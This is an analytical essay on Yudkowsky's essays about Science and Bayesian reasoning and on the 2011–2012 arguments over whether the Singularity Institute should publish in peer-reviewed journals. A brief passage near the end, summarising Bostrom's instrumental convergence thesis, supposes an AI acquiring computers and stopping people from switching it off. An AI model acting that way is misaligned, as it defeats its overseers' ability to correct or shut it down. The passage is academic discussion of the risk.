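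A commenter on *[SEQ RERUN] Science Doesn't Trust Your Rationality* asked how anyone could make sure that a probability calculation wasn't just another kind of armchair reasoning. Yudkowsky's reply to this sort of worry is that a prior isn't a matter of taste, and if you can't look it up, you have a new guessing problem and must do your best with it. That is a good rule for an honest person, but it doesn't help someone who has guessed badly and can't tell. Yudkowsky concedes this in *No Safe Defense, Not Even Science*: "You don't know what your own priors are, let alone if they're any good."

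Long arguments make this worse. Yudkowsky warns that one mistake in a hundred steps can carry a Bayesian anywhere, whereas an experimenter who goes wrong will at worst waste a couple of decades before another experiment puts things right. If each of the hundred steps has a 99% chance of being correct, and the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are correct is

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

An argument in which every step looks nearly certain is then more likely than not to contain a mistake somewhere.

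One of Yudkowsky's readers found the case for many-worlds perfectly logical, but thought it almost too good to be true that he now understood what plenty of brilliant physicists still didn't. He was rightly suspicious of himself for believing the first believable explanation he had met. Yudkowsky was delighted with the comment and opened *The Dilemma* with it, using it to loosen readers' allegiance to Science. The reader could also have taken his suspicion as a reason to show the argument to a physicist who disagreed with it.

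Robin Hanson raised a similar problem in the comments on *No Safe Defense, Not Even Science* (Yudkowsky, 2008). Yudkowsky had written that people who lose trust in the sanity of those around them seem able to judge strange ideas on their merits. Hanson thought that losing this trust makes some people more rational and others more deluded. If he was right, a community of people who have lost it particularly needs outside critics, because its members can't easily tell which group they are in.

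A referee can do part of this job even when an experiment can't. No experiment can currently distinguish many-worlds from collapse, but a specialist can ask how the author counted the bits and what the count leaves out. So the self-deception that Yudkowsky describes well is, if anything, an argument for peer review.

### Questions that nobody can test yet

In *When Science Can't Help*, Yudkowsky discusses questions that nobody can test now but that have large consequences for the future. His main example is cryonics, which means freezing people after they die, in the hope that later technology will revive them. Some people reject it because nobody has yet revived a frozen person. Yudkowsky repeats a friend's remark that this is like refusing to get into an ambulance until it has reached the hospital.

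Yudkowsky's point about evidence is sound. A lack of evidence counts against a claim only to the extent that you would expect to see evidence if the claim were true. If snake oil cured cancer, doctors would be reporting recoveries, so the lack of such reports is strong evidence against it. Future technology might revive frozen people even though present technology can't, so the lack of revivals is much weaker evidence against cryonics. Yudkowsky also says that the scientific verdict on cryonics is "not proven", and that anyone who takes this as a rejection is misapplying the rules of Science.

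The dangers of advanced AI raise the same kind of question. He mentions extinction in an aside at the end, joking that sometimes the experimental result that refutes your theory is that your whole species has been wiped out, after which you may try another hypothesis. In 2008 nobody could test whether an AI smarter than people would be safe, and an experiment that settled the question might kill everyone. A researcher who expected every referee to demand an experiment would have had little reason to submit a paper on the subject.

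Many journals don't require experiments. Philosophers, mathematicians and economic theorists often publish arguments without them, and their referees judge the reasoning. Yudkowsky's complaint about Science applies to laboratory sciences that accept only new experimental results, and AI risk papers could have gone to a journal such as *Minds and Machines*.

There is still a good reason to be strict about tests. *Do We Need to Change the Definition of Science?*, a post on a blog hosted by Columbia University's mathematics department, discusses the magazine article that Yudkowsky had quoted with approval. The post criticizes physicists who say that a new particle collider will test string theory, when the collider is very unlikely to produce any evidence for or against it, and calls this wishful thinking. A Bayesian should agree, since an experiment that will probably come out the same way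 whether or not the theory is true can't move the odds much.

### Finding the right idea early

In *Faster Than Science*, Yudkowsky argues that thinking of a theory, which has to happen before anyone can test it, is usually the harder part and that the rules of Science don't cover it. About 4 billion equations can be written in 32 bits. If one of them is right and you have no idea which, each starts with a probability of about 1 in 4 billion. He says it takes far more evidence to raise the right one to 10% than to raise it from there to 90%.

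Raising an equation's probability from 1 in 4.3 billion to 10% means multiplying the odds by about 480 million, which is nearly 29 doublings. Going from 10% to 90% multiplies them by 81, a little over 6 doublings. So by the time a scientist has good reason to take the equation seriously, they already have more than four-fifths of the evidence needed to reach 90%, measured in doublings, and the experiment that everybody remembers supplies the rest.

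In the most famous example, from *Einstein's Speed*, Einstein worked out general relativity, his theory of gravity, with almost no new data. He had noticed what the known laws of physics had in common and asked what a law of gravity of the same character would look like. When somebody asked what he would have done if the 1919 eclipse observations had contradicted his theory, he said he would have felt sorry for God, because the theory was correct. Yudkowsky thinks this confidence was reasonable, though arrogant by the usual rules, because Einstein must already have had a great deal of evidence to pick that theory out of so many.

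Yudkowsky attaches several warnings that his critics tend to leave out. He notes that history remembers the people who reasoned correctly from the least evidence, because they got there first, and forgets those who tried and failed. He says he isn't describing a victory of casual opinions over professional scientists, and he advises people to rely on pure thought only where experiments are too costly or dangerous. Einstein's reasoning also took years of professional work. His example supports confidence in a good argument, but it doesn't support keeping that argument out of journals. He sent his 1905 paper on relativity to a leading physics journal while he was working in a patent office, though German journals of the time rarely used outside referees.

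A commenter called poke argued that scientists already learn how to find good hypotheses. The textbook account of science may leave this skill out, he said, but scientists spend much of their time developing it, and a long apprenticeship sets beginners on the right course. Yudkowsky answered in *Do Scientists Already Know This Stuff?* He admitted that he hadn't been through an apprenticeship himself, but he saw plenty of scientists making the mistakes he had made at eighteen. The physicist Roger Penrose, for example, believed that quantum gravity causes consciousness, which is close to the young Yudkowsky's own theory. Yudkowsky doubted that anybody had ever warned Penrose against it.

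He also doubted that scientists who describe life in 2050 for journalists had heard of the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of finding a detailed story more probable than a vague one. Each added detail could turn out false, so it can only make the story less likely.

Penrose is a fair example of a great scientist whose training didn't protect him from an idea that many specialists reject. But Yudkowsky was judging apprenticeship from a few public failures. He couldn't see the bad ideas that supervisors had talked their students out of in private, which would be evidence against his view. He does allow that great scientists often have several great students, perhaps because they pass on skills they can't put into words. If so, someone without a supervisor misses skills that he couldn't get from books.

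Status comes up only in passing. Jeffreyssai says that proposing new theories was once reserved for people of high rank. In *Faster Than Science*, Yudkowsky suggests that some physicists will accept many-worlds only when enough colleagues have done so to make them comfortable, and he calls academic science "a highly inefficient processor of evidence". He also says that opponents of evolutionary psychology in positions of academic power kept demanding more evidence long after it was clear who was winning. He names no papers or people, so readers can't check the charge. He didn't attempt a proper account of academic incentives until *Inadequate Equilibria* in 2017.

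### Hallquist and Alexander

The essays made a poor impression on some outsiders. In September 2010 a sceptical blogger at Rationally Speaking meant to read only *The Dilemma* but read three of the posts, and remarked that it may not have been the most productive hour of his life. He already had a low opinion of Yudkowsky's circle from earlier encounters. Without a journal's approval, Yudkowsky depended on readers like him being willing to spend time on the work.

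The blogger Chris Hallquist, who also writes as Topher, made a more serious attack in an article that accused LessWrong of being "against scientific rationality" and of having crackpot tendencies. Alexander's 2015 reply on Slate Star Codex quoted him at length. Hallquist accepted that an ideal reasoner might not need the rules of science, but he said people are not ideal reasoners, and dropping the rules would be like abolishing the police because Superman wouldn't need them. He argued that social institutions may be the only way for ordinary people to make progress on really hard questions. He also thought it strange to complain that scientists took thirty years over a problem, since the person complaining either has a faster method or doesn't.

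Yudkowsky had hinted that he had a secret solution to the problem of consciousness. Hallquist then compared this to a competent scientist refusing to submit work for peer review, and argued that even top experts make mistakes, so other experts have to check their work.

Alexander found little evidence for the charge of secrecy beyond a note to readers of Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction. In it, Yudkowsky offered to auction a day of his time and said the buyer could ask for the secret of consciousness, among other things. But he had also put between half a million and a million words of philosophy online for anyone to criticise, and had argued about consciousness with the philosopher David Chalmers in the comments on one of his posts. He had told readers of the physics series to check a textbook or ask a physicist they trusted.

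On the larger charge, Alexander said that LessWrong wanted scientists to be stricter and to have more tools. In his own work as a psychiatrist, he said, two of the best psychiatrists in his state would give him opposite answers to a patient's question, each sure that the research supported their answer, and the patient couldn't wait fifty years for better studies. He also cited an unusually well-conducted analysis of many experiments that found strong statistical evidence for psychic powers. Scientists don't believe it, because psychic powers were so improbable to begin with. Alexander thinks they are already putting Bayes ahead of Science by doing so, and he wants them to do it carefully.

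This is a better example than many-worlds because few readers will want to defend psychic powers. It is also a more cautious use of priors. Alexander uses a low prior to resist a surprising published result, while Yudkowsky uses a high one to become nearly certain of something without an experiment. A reader could easily accept Alexander's argument and still doubt Yudkowsky's.

Alexander refutes the charge of secrecy but not Hallquist's point about checking. Yudkowsky said he was relying mostly on the fact that neither Aaronson, nor Hanson, nor any of several thousand readers had told him his physics was wrong. By his own rule in *When Science Can't Help*, their silence is evidence only to the extent that they would have pointed out a mistake. Aaronson is an expert on quantum computing and would probably have objected to a gross error. But neither he nor anyone else had agreed to go through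 the argument step by step, as a referee would.

One commenter under Alexander's post thought academic philosophy more rational than LessWrong because academic philosophers have to answer objections, while objections to LessWrong's claims often go unanswered. Alexander replied that he wouldn't want Derrida, Heidegger and Foucault to vet his beliefs about ethics. He also asked why LessWrong's members couldn't split off and talk only to each other, as other schools of philosophy have done, though he wasn't recommending it. Another commenter answered that philosophers in English-speaking universities already debated most of LessWrong's favourite positions, and that many of them agreed with LessWrong. He thought it would be odd if the community had needed those philosophers to start the debates but could safely ignore everything they wrote afterwards.

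### What the essays say about journals

Yudkowsky does not tell his readers to stay out of journals in any of the ten essays from *The Failures of Eld Science* to *Einstein's Speed*. When he mentions editors, he treats their standards as a minimum. A lucky student, he writes, may have a famous mentor who says, "Be more careful than the journal editors demand." The closest the essays come to an objection to publishing is in the story about Jeffreyssai, where a student thinks that the old scientists got no practice at solving deep mysteries because whoever solved one published the answer at once. Yudkowsky evidently did not take this as advice, since he explained quantum mechanics on a public blog.

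He came closer to the subject nine months earlier, in *Scientific Evidence, Legal Evidence, Rational Evidence* (2007). He imagines a police commissioner telling you privately who runs organised crime in your city. You would be foolish not to believe it, but a court shouldn't jail the man on the commissioner's word, because commissioners with that power would soon abuse it. Yudkowsky thinks scientific knowledge similarly needs extra standards, to protect a pool of especially reliable beliefs that anybody can test without trusting an authority. A person may reasonably believe many things that don't yet belong in the pool.

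On this account, somebody can be almost certain of a theory and still want strict reviewers to decide whether it counts as public knowledge. Yudkowsky's one complaint about journals in the essay is that many charge for access. He would prefer only open, public knowledge to count as science, and he imagines a future in which people call a paper scientific only if it appears in an open-access journal. A reader objected that most scientists could already get articles through their libraries or by asking the author. Even if Yudkowsky was right, his complaint is a reason to choose an open-access journal, and some already existed.

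The essays could have made journals seem less worthwhile to people who joined the community in 2008 or later, but they can't have started Yudkowsky's habit of publishing on websites, which was eight years old by then.

In *No Safe Defense, Not Even Science*, Yudkowsky says that at eighteen, around 1998, he already acknowledged that academia was slow, wasted resources, played favourites and mistreated its heretics. This puts the criticism before the founding of the institute, though he was recalling it ten years later. He also says he acknowledged these faults "dutifully", as something any sensible person would admit, and went on trusting Science.

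## The argument over journal publishing, 2011 to 2012

Muehlhauser started this argument from outside the institute. He had recently left a job in information technology to write about Friendly AI, and he warned that he couldn't afford to do it for long. By then he had read about 80% of the literature on machine ethics, the academic study of how to make machines behave morally. He thought that on the most important questions the field was still behind where Yudkowsky had been in about 2001. In his March 2011 post, *How SIAI could publish in mainstream cognitive science journals*, he partly blamed the institute for this, because it had not shared its ideas with these academics in their journals or in terms they would recognise.

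### Five reasons to publish

He first gave four reasons for the institute to change. Journal articles would make it more credible to the many donors who know how they differ from conference papers. Its views would look less "cult-like" to everyone else. Its staff would waste less time on basic questions, such as why nobody should just program an AI to maximise human happiness. A short article with references could answer that question, whereas the existing answer was spread over dozens of blog posts that depended on one another. And some very clever people might make progress on Friendly AI once they could read about it in familiar language.

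The fifth reason was to invite criticism. Muehlhauser added it after a commenter told him this should be the main purpose of publishing anything.

Some readers took the post for an ultimatum, so he added a note saying it wasn't one. He suspected that many people at the institute already wanted to publish in journals but lacked the time and know-how, since nobody there seemed to have trained mainly in philosophy. He admitted that the researchers worked faster by staying out of journals, because they didn't have to read hundreds of "mostly useless papers" first. The remark is dismissive of the literature, but it is mainly a complaint about effort, and someone who trusted referees completely could share it.

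LessWrong's readers liked Muehlhauser's advice. The post had 42 upvotes when a reader asked whether to move it to the main page, and another said that a handful of people had been asking for this for a year or more. An academic in a different field guessed that readers were upvoting partly because they wished the institute would follow the advice. Upvoting takes no effort, but the community evidently had no settled norm against journals in 2011.

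### Rewriting "Coherent Extrapolated Volition"

Muehlhauser illustrated what an article would involve by imagining that he and Yudkowsky were writing "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" for a journal in 2004. They would first have to place the paper in a field. About two dozen works existed on designing an AI's goals so that it behaves ethically, under names such as "artificial morality" and "computational ethics". Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky would have to cite these works and choose a name for the field.

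They would then have to deal with the word "volition". Yudkowsky explained it with a diamond hidden in one of two boxes. You guess box A, but the diamond is in box B. You decide to take box A, but your volition, in his sense, is to have box B. Philosophers already had terms for this, such as "informed desire", meaning what people would want if they knew all the relevant facts, and had argued about it at length. A journal would expect the authors either to pick an existing version and cite the people who used it, or to explain why they needed a new word.

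"Extrapolation" was a bigger problem, because Yudkowsky used the word for two different operations. In the diamond example, you want the diamond as an end and box A only as a means of getting it. Correcting your mistake about the boxes changes only the means. But Yudkowsky also wanted to extrapolate what people would want if they thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and "had grown up farther together", which could change their ends. Muehlhauser said philosophers keep these two ideas apart for good reasons, and that blending them without justification would definitely keep the paper out of mainstream journals.

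The distinction matters a great deal for building such an AI. To correct your means, the AI needs to know what you want and where the diamond is, but to work out your future ends, it needs a theory of how people change and a way to decide which changes count as improvements. You might want different things if you grew up among different people, and the diamond example doesn't help the AI choose between the possible versions of you. According to Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky agreed that the distinction was useful but had left it out because the paper didn't go into enough detail to need it.

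Other changes were smaller. A philosopher would write "uncertainty" and "inconsistency" where Yudkowsky wrote "spread" and "muddle". A paper on how complicated human wishes are would have to cite the neuroscience of pleasure and desire, which Muehlhauser thought overwhelmingly supported Yudkowsky anyway.

The choice of vocabulary had practical consequences. When Wei Dai did a quick search on the philosophers' terms, he found that some of his objections to Yudkowsky's theory were standard objections to similar theories in philosophy. Muehlhauser had tried to read "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" a few times, but problems like the double meaning of "extrapolation" confused him so much that he gave up before he fully understood it. He did so even though he admired Yudkowsky and was about to devote his career to the subject. A referee who made Yudkowsky separate the two meanings would have helped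 Muehlhauser.

### Yudkowsky's replies

Yudkowsky agreed that "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" needed rewriting, but he didn't much want to rewrite it for philosophers. He asked readers whether they agreed that a journal article merely lets academics discuss an idea "without losing face". He suggested that the writer would still need to write a second essay for people, including philosophers, who really wanted to understand the idea.

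Distrust and effort were both reasons not to publish in journals. If journal publication makes an idea acceptable for academics to discuss but doesn't help them understand it, the only benefit is social. The author also has to write everything twice.

Several readers disagreed. One had nearly always found academic philosophy papers clear, and was baffled that somebody who cited academic philosophers so often could mean this seriously. Muehlhauser asked whether Bostrom's journal articles on very similar subjects needed translating. Yudkowsky conceded that Bostrom wrote clearly. The exception is awkward for Yudkowsky because it shows that an author could write readably on these subjects and still get through peer review.

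Yudkowsky was reacting to a paper on informed desire by the philosopher David Sobel, which Muehlhauser had linked to. He had looked there for ideas he could use, but stopped after a couple of pages and decided not to go on unless somebody produced a "human-readable version". Muehlhauser, who had given up on Yudkowsky's own prose in much the same way, thought Yudkowsky was wise to stop, though he called the paper one of the major works on the subject.

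Yudkowsky also wasn't sure that he wanted to bring the ethics of Friendly AI into a field where people could gain prestige by writing papers that were hard to read. He wondered about keeping out anyone who couldn't write plain English. Muehlhauser answered that he couldn't stop them. He said machine ethics was becoming a major field whether Yudkowsky joined it or not, and a clear paper might stand out among the proposals for machines that follow Kant. Yudkowsky's comment about prestige is the closest he came in the thread to the claim that distrust kept him out. But he was complaining about what philosophers reward, not about slowness or the weighing of evidence, which were his main complaints in 2008.

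On audience, Muehlhauser replied that researchers on artificial general intelligence (AGI) were the people who read *IEEE Intelligent Systems* and *Minds and Machines*, and that those journals expected the style he had described. If he was right, Yudkowsky should have wanted journal articles for half of his chosen audience.

But Yudkowsky's plans fit what he said about his readers. In February 2011, the month before Muehlhauser's post, the institute told GiveWell that Yudkowsky was turning the Sequences into two marketable books on rationality. He would also attend that year's AGI conference, where he hoped to make connections that would later help him build a Friendly AI team. He had therefore planned to reach the public and AGI researchers before Muehlhauser's post, so he can't have invented his preference for those readers as an excuse.

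His remaining reason was that the institute had too few people who could write such papers. He thought a "real professor" might supervise a visiting postdoctoral researcher who would write them, but that hiring such a professor wouldn't be easy. Muehlhauser mentioned that the institute was also working hard on chapters for an academic Springer volume on the Singularity. People at the institute would probably not have worked on these chapters, or considered how to hire a professor, if they had ruled out academic publishing on principle.

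### Four reasons not to publish

In April 2011 Muehlhauser posted a list called *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals*. He said he had recently become aware of these reasons and thought them pretty good. According to the list, texts on websites, such as Yudkowsky's essays and Bostrom's preprints, seemed to have received more attention and done more good than journal articles. Articles took a lot of time, money and expertise, and had to get past biased reviewers and journals that disliked novelty. It was easier to work with academics who had already overcome these obstacles and to influence them, as Shulman was doing.

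He didn't say where the reasons came from. A reader noted that his case for publishing had been much more detailed and asked whether a proper argument would follow. He said he probably wouldn't take the time.

Only the complaint about reviewers and novelty expresses distrust, and in the inequality pB − C > A it lowers the estimate of p, whereas distrust usually lowers B. Somebody who expects referees to punish new ideas may badly want their approval and still not submit, because p looks too small. In that case it matters whether the expectation is correct, and the institute had hardly tested it.

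The point about websites is weaker than it looks. As one commenter noted, Bostrom's preprints presumably went on to appear in journals. An author who posts a preprint and then submits it gets the benefit of the website either way. A then drops out of the comparison, and the condition for submitting becomes

pB > C

Some readers' preference for websites is therefore a reason to post papers online, but it is a reason to avoid journals only if researchers could have used the time they spent on journal style to produce something better.

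There was some evidence that a text could reach academics without a journal. One commenter had read a doctoral dissertation on how to act when you are unsure which moral theory is right. It came from Rutgers, whose philosophy department was second in the world in the usual ranking. The introduction named John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* and Yudkowsky's "Creating Friendly AI" as the dissertation's three inspirations, and discussed Yudkowsky's text at the greatest length. No journal had published "Creating Friendly AI" or was ever likely to. The commenter added that many papers cited Yudkowsky's online introduction to Bayesian reasoning.

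This is impressive for a text on a website, but it is a single dissertation, and there is no way to know how many philosophers would have used "Creating Friendly AI" if they had come across it. The commenter still wanted the institute to publish in journals. Another reader found on Google Scholar that both of Yudkowsky's chapters in *Global Catastrophic Risks* already had more citations than the online introduction, although they were much more recent. Publishing in a university press book seems to have attracted citations better than publishing on the website.

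Other commenters described what authors gain from journal publishing. One said that answering referees' detailed criticisms usually turns a pretty good paper into a really good one. He thought referees also stop authors from misrepresenting opponents or reviewing earlier work selectively, which readers outside the field can't easily check for. A mathematician said that people in his field were a little more likely to read a preprint once a good journal had accepted it.

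The thread then turned to Grigori Perelman, who proved the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in topology, in papers he posted online and never submitted to a journal. One reader offered this as proof that being correct matters more than being published. Another pointed out that refereed accounts of the proof followed, and that the prize rules required the solution to stand unchallenged in refereed print for some years before Perelman could be offered the million dollars. A third wondered whether anyone would have noticed the papers if Perelman had been just "some guy". Perelman had a reputation among mathematicians, which gave them good reason to check what he posted. Yudkowsky had no such standing among philosophers or AI researchers, so he was much less likely to get his work checked by posting it online.

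None of the four reasons addresses how the absence looked to outsiders. One commenter paraphrased a speaker at a sceptics' conference as saying that if you haven't passed peer review, it is almost certainly because you can't. Another quoted an essay that called enthusiasm for the Singularity a religion, partly because its followers didn't seem interested in writing for peer-reviewed journals. These critics were guessing at motives they couldn't know, but a research institute that stays out of journals for ten years invites such guesses, whatever its real reasons.

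One reader had the opposite worry, that if the institute published in bad journals, those journals could boast of papers by "high-status rationalists". Someone suggested in reply that the institute should first make sure it was good enough to have such problems. The worry shows a very low opinion of journals, but it came from a commenter, and no researcher at the institute took it up.

### Vance's eleven complaints

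In June 2012 Alyssa Vance, a LessWrong contributor, argued that academic papers are a terrible way to discuss the things LessWrong cared about. Her eleven complaints included that papers take months or years to appear, that most people outside universities can't get them, and that virtually no one reads them or can easily be persuaded to. She also said that papers seldom win philosophical arguments, that their prestige doesn't extend beyond a small part of society, and that neither the community nor its ideas had come from academia.

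The other three complaints were about academia's judgement. Vance said that academia selects for conformity and that its "moderation", meaning editors and referees, is very strict and badly run. She also said that papers break the "bottom line" rule, a principle from the Sequences that arguments found after you have written down your conclusion do nothing to make it more likely.

Muehlhauser, by then the institute's executive director, answered her point by point. He no longer agreed with either of his 2011 posts. He now said that almost all Friendly AI research took place in conversations, emails, mailing lists and forums, and that most of the institute's papers drew on material from there. The day before, he had talked about Friendly AI for three hours with Yudkowsky, Anna Salamon and the researcher Paul Christiano. He said they had covered more ground than a 20-page paper could, because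 they shared so much background that nobody had written up. When he listed his purposes in publishing, he didn't think to include original research.

This admission supports the idea that the researchers preferred other ways of working, but some of those were private. Unlike a LessWrong post, a three-hour conversation between four people who already agree about the background isn't open to criticism from outsiders.

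He wanted papers to interest clever people whom cheaper methods didn't reach, save the staff from explaining everything in person, and gain credibility with the people who mattered to the institute. Papers would also show that the institute could do serious research, and writing them made him express himself clearly and check what others had found. He contrasted them with a long online debate between Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, in which he said every other paragraph had five possible meanings and there were no references to check.

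He thought that most of Vance's practical complaints rested on a misunderstanding of the institute's position. The institute posted preprints to avoid the delay and put all its publications on its website to avoid the access problem. He had been asking people who worked on existential risk what had influenced them, and many cited Yudkowsky's two chapters in *Global Catastrophic Risks* or Bostrom's paper "Astronomical Waste". He named only Nick Beckstead and Jason Matheny because he hadn't yet asked the others for permission. A commenter said that Bostrom's papers had made him much more interested, partly because they were peer-reviewed but mostly because they were clear, rigorous and self-contained.

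Muehlhauser wasn't much worried about conformity either. He said that plenty of journals were likely to take the kind of papers the institute wrote, and that some already had. He thought *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, might reject a paper he had written with Bostrom for being too philosophical, in which case they would send it elsewhere. He had received both useful and useless comments on his two chapters in the Springer volume, and the useful ones had helped him make the chapters much better.

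Vance replied that if the researchers still preferred conversation, that was evidence against papers. She had just heard of a graduate student who spent hundreds of hours over a year trying to get something published. Muehlhauser answered that academics put up with this because their careers depend on publishing in particular journals, while his staff's careers did not. If a journal asked for 30 hours of revisions that didn't improve a paper, they would try another journal.

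She also applied Yudkowsky's 2008 argument about PhDs to journals. When impressive people said that they wouldn't pay attention to work without peer review, she doubted that this was their true rejection, and thought they wouldn't take the institute seriously anyway. Muehlhauser disagreed. He said that famous physicists receive several supposed theories of everything a month, and that asking whether the author has bothered to pass peer review is a pretty useful way to choose between them.

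Vance's best suggestion was to skip the journals and write well-organised blog posts with citations, which she thought would take fairly little effort. Muehlhauser said it might take much more than she supposed. "Eliezer finds it very difficult to do that kind of work," he wrote, giving this as the reason Yudkowsky's papers still read like long blog posts with very few citations. "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" had none, although philosophers had been discussing its subject for centuries.

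This is hard to reconcile with distrust being the main cause. If Yudkowsky had only wanted to avoid referees, he could still have written scholarly papers for his own website, where he had only himself to satisfy. According to his director, he found the writing itself hard. Distrust may still have made him less willing to learn to write them. One commenter thought that writing for publication would be excellent discipline for him and would stop him from reinventing other people's ideas. Somebody replied that Muehlhauser and his research assistants were now taking care of this.

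Some readers thought Vance had misdescribed how academics use papers. A researcher with a doctorate in experimental psychology, who was hoping to work with the rationalists, said that academics argue about unfinished work at conferences and read papers to see what other laboratories have done, rather than using papers as a discussion forum. He accepted that the delays and paywalls were real, and said most academics hated paywalls too. But he thought selecting for conformity was more useful than harmful, because a field has to protect itself from crackpots, even if this sometimes shuts out good ideas.

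He was surely right about the "bottom line" complaint. Authors put the conclusion in the abstract to save the reader's time, and they usually wrote it after doing the research. The rule is about the order in which people think, which readers can't infer from the order of the printed page.

Another commenter said that researchers circulate drafts among interested colleagues long before publication, and that the published version fixes the text so that people aren't arguing about different drafts. If this description is accurate, academics and the institute worked in much the same way, through talk and drafts, except that the institute mostly skipped formal publication. The commenter also warned that the alternative to academic training was to become an "epic-level autodidact", which he said usually goes wrong.

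### Karnofsky on endorsements and confidence

A month before Vance's post, the institute had faced a more serious critic, Holden Karnofsky, the co-executive director of GiveWell, who had been asking about its research for some time. In Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), an edited record of a phone call, he asked Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a supporter of the institute, whether it had produced specific papers or tools that would help make AI friendly. Tallinn said he knew only a limited amount about its research. He thought its most important contribution by far was pointing out the problem.

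In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, published in May 2012, Karnofsky advised donors not to give money to the institute. Some of his objections concerned the theory of Friendly AI, and others concerned whether anyone had checked the institute's work. He noted its "lack of impressive endorsements". He thought it had published a great deal of argument without clearly answering three basic objections. He also thought its staff were too confident of their own rationality and too selective about whose feedback they took seriously, preferring people who shared their assumptions. He added that they had passed up chances to test themselves by aiming for achievements that outsiders would recognise.

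Karnofsky suggested that the institute might develop a harmless but useful invention, preferably one it could sell, or seek better endorsements. He didn't require journal articles in particular. Muehlhauser replied that commercial products would distract the staff from their work, and that a group making forecasts about the next thirty years can't get quick feedback on them. But a referee's report takes months, so it is one of the faster tests available to an organisation whose predictions nobody can yet check, even though it tests the argument and not the forecast. Muehlhauser himself observed that FHI did the same kind of forecasting and had produced many peer-reviewed publications.

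A LessWrong reader raised a related worry in *How are you going to address the perceived and actual lack of rigor associated with SIAI?* He feared that if the institute ever had abundant money and talented researchers, it would try to build a Friendly AI without adequately weighing the costs and benefits. He wanted it to publish the reasons for every major strategic decision. He took the institute's subject seriously, and his concern was much like Karnofsky's.

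Muehlhauser read Karnofsky's critique in draft and told him that most of his complaints were either correct or ones the institute had never clearly answered in writing. He said that, as far as he knew, the institute hadn't tried very hard to get endorsements. He thought its people were generally more rational than most but had often overestimated themselves, himself included. When he became director and phoned the institute's advisers, most of them told him that nobody there had ever asked them for advice.

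The advisers had already agreed to help, so they posed no threat of rejection, and calling them would have taken little effort. Neither gatekeeping nor the labour of scholarly writing can explain why nobody rang them, but overconfidence or ordinary disorganisation might. Yudkowsky, commenting on the same critique, said he had known he couldn't run the organisation, and that the people he had hoped would run it hadn't managed to either.

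Muehlhauser pointed out in reply that the leading AI textbook spent several pages on AI risk and Friendly AI, discussing Yudkowsky's work while ignoring the much larger field of machine ethics. This was remarkable recognition for a writer with so few academic publications. Muehlhauser also thought that the Sequences and Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction had raised more awareness of AI risk than a set of clear academic papers normally would have.

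He said that writing up the vague arguments took people who were clever enough to do the research and willing to accept a charity's pay and give up a possible university career. Until recently the institute had mostly worked on building a movement, because it lacked both the money and the people for a research team, which he thought would cost at least a few million dollars a year.

He also described a division of labour. FHI could lend Oxford's credibility to the subject and produce peer-reviewed papers, while the institute could do odder things and hire people with unusual backgrounds. Bostrom had said much the same, and one reader had proposed the same arrangement in April 2011, phrased as a question. If the institute's staff saw it this way, they could respect journals and still leave them to FHI. But Muehlhauser wrote after ten years in which the institute had published no journal articles,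 and he doesn't show that anybody had planned this division.

The institute seems to have wanted academic output before Muehlhauser took over. Someone who knew its visiting fellows programme recalled that it scored participants on an internal points system, and that they did well by earning upvotes on LessWrong or writing conference papers.

### How often distrust comes up

The people in these exchanges gave 26 reasons for not publishing in journals, or for having published so little. The table sorts the reasons by the explanation each fits best. "Other channels" covers a preference for different readers, for forums and conversation, or for different work.

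| Who gave the reasons | Training | Cost | Other channels | Distrust | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muehlhauser, March 2011 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Yudkowsky, March 2011 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Muehlhauser, April 2011 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Vance, June 2012 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Muehlhauser's replies, 2012 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 6 | 13 | 6 | 0 |

Distrust accounts for six of the 26 reasons, a little under a quarter. Several reasons could go in more than one column. Yudkowsky's separate essay, for example, counts here as distrust but would also take time. Vance was arguing about what people should do, not explaining what the institute had done. Without her list, distrust accounts for three of 15, two of them Yudkowsky's.

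Counting the reasons can't show how much each one mattered, and Yudkowsky's opinion mattered more than anyone else's because he had set the institute's habits. Half of the reasons he gave in 2011 express distrust. But according to Muehlhauser, he also found scholarly writing very difficult, which would have given him a motive to think badly of it.

Nobody in these discussions, including the people who were angriest about referees, mentioned a journal rejecting one of the institute's papers. The closest case was the paper for *Communications of the ACM*, which Muehlhauser was still waiting to hear about.

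## How researchers with university posts fared, 2003 to 2014

The institute's supporters complained about referees before submitting much work to them. Other people, mostly in university posts, were writing about the same dangers in those years, and their experience gives some idea of how journals would have treated the institute's papers.

### Bostrom and the Future of Humanity Institute

Nick Bostrom, who has a doctorate in philosophy, published "Astronomical Waste" in the refereed journal *Utilitas* in 2003, two years before FHI opened. If humanity spreads through space, vast numbers of people could live good lives there. Utilitarians, who want the greatest possible total of wellbeing, might conclude that we should hurry, because every year of delay wastes resources. Bostrom argued that on their own principles they should care much more about whether humanity survives at all. Suppose,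 to take a round number, that the future could last a billion years. A year's delay loses about a billionth of its value, while cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point gains a hundredth of it. The cut in risk is then worth

(1/100) ÷ (1/1,000,000,000) = 10,000,000 years of delay

A mainstream ethics journal published this, though it is at least as odd as most of what the institute put on its website. Sandberg calls the paper foundational and widely cited, but it is about threats to humanity in general and contains little about AI.

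Bostrom's "The Superintelligent Will" (2012) is a closer comparison. It appeared in *Minds and Machines*, another refereed journal, and *Three new papers on AI risk*, a LessWrong post from that year, summarises its two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones. For instance, an AI that wants to cure cancer has reason to acquire more computers and to stop anybody switching it off, and so does an AI that wants to make paperclips.

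Sandberg writes that FHI formalised many discussions already under way among people worried about AI, and he gives these two theses as examples. So ideas that had circulated on forums got into a refereed journal once someone with the right training wrote them up in the expected form.

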